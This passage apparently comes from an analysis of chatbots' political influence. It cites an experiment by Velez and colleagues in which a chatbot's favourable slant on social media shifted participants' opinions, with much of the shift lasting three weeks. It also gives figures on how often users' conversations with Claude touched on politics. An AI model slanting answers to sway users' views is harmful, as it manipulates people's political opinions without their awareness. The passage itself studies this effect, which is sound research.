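A chatbot's ordinary lean doesn't exactly match either treatment, because it can affect the answer whenever a user asks about politics but isn't an effort to change a particular opinion. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question the user has raised may therefore affect opinions more than the 1-point result suggests.

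The total effect depends on how often users raise such questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.
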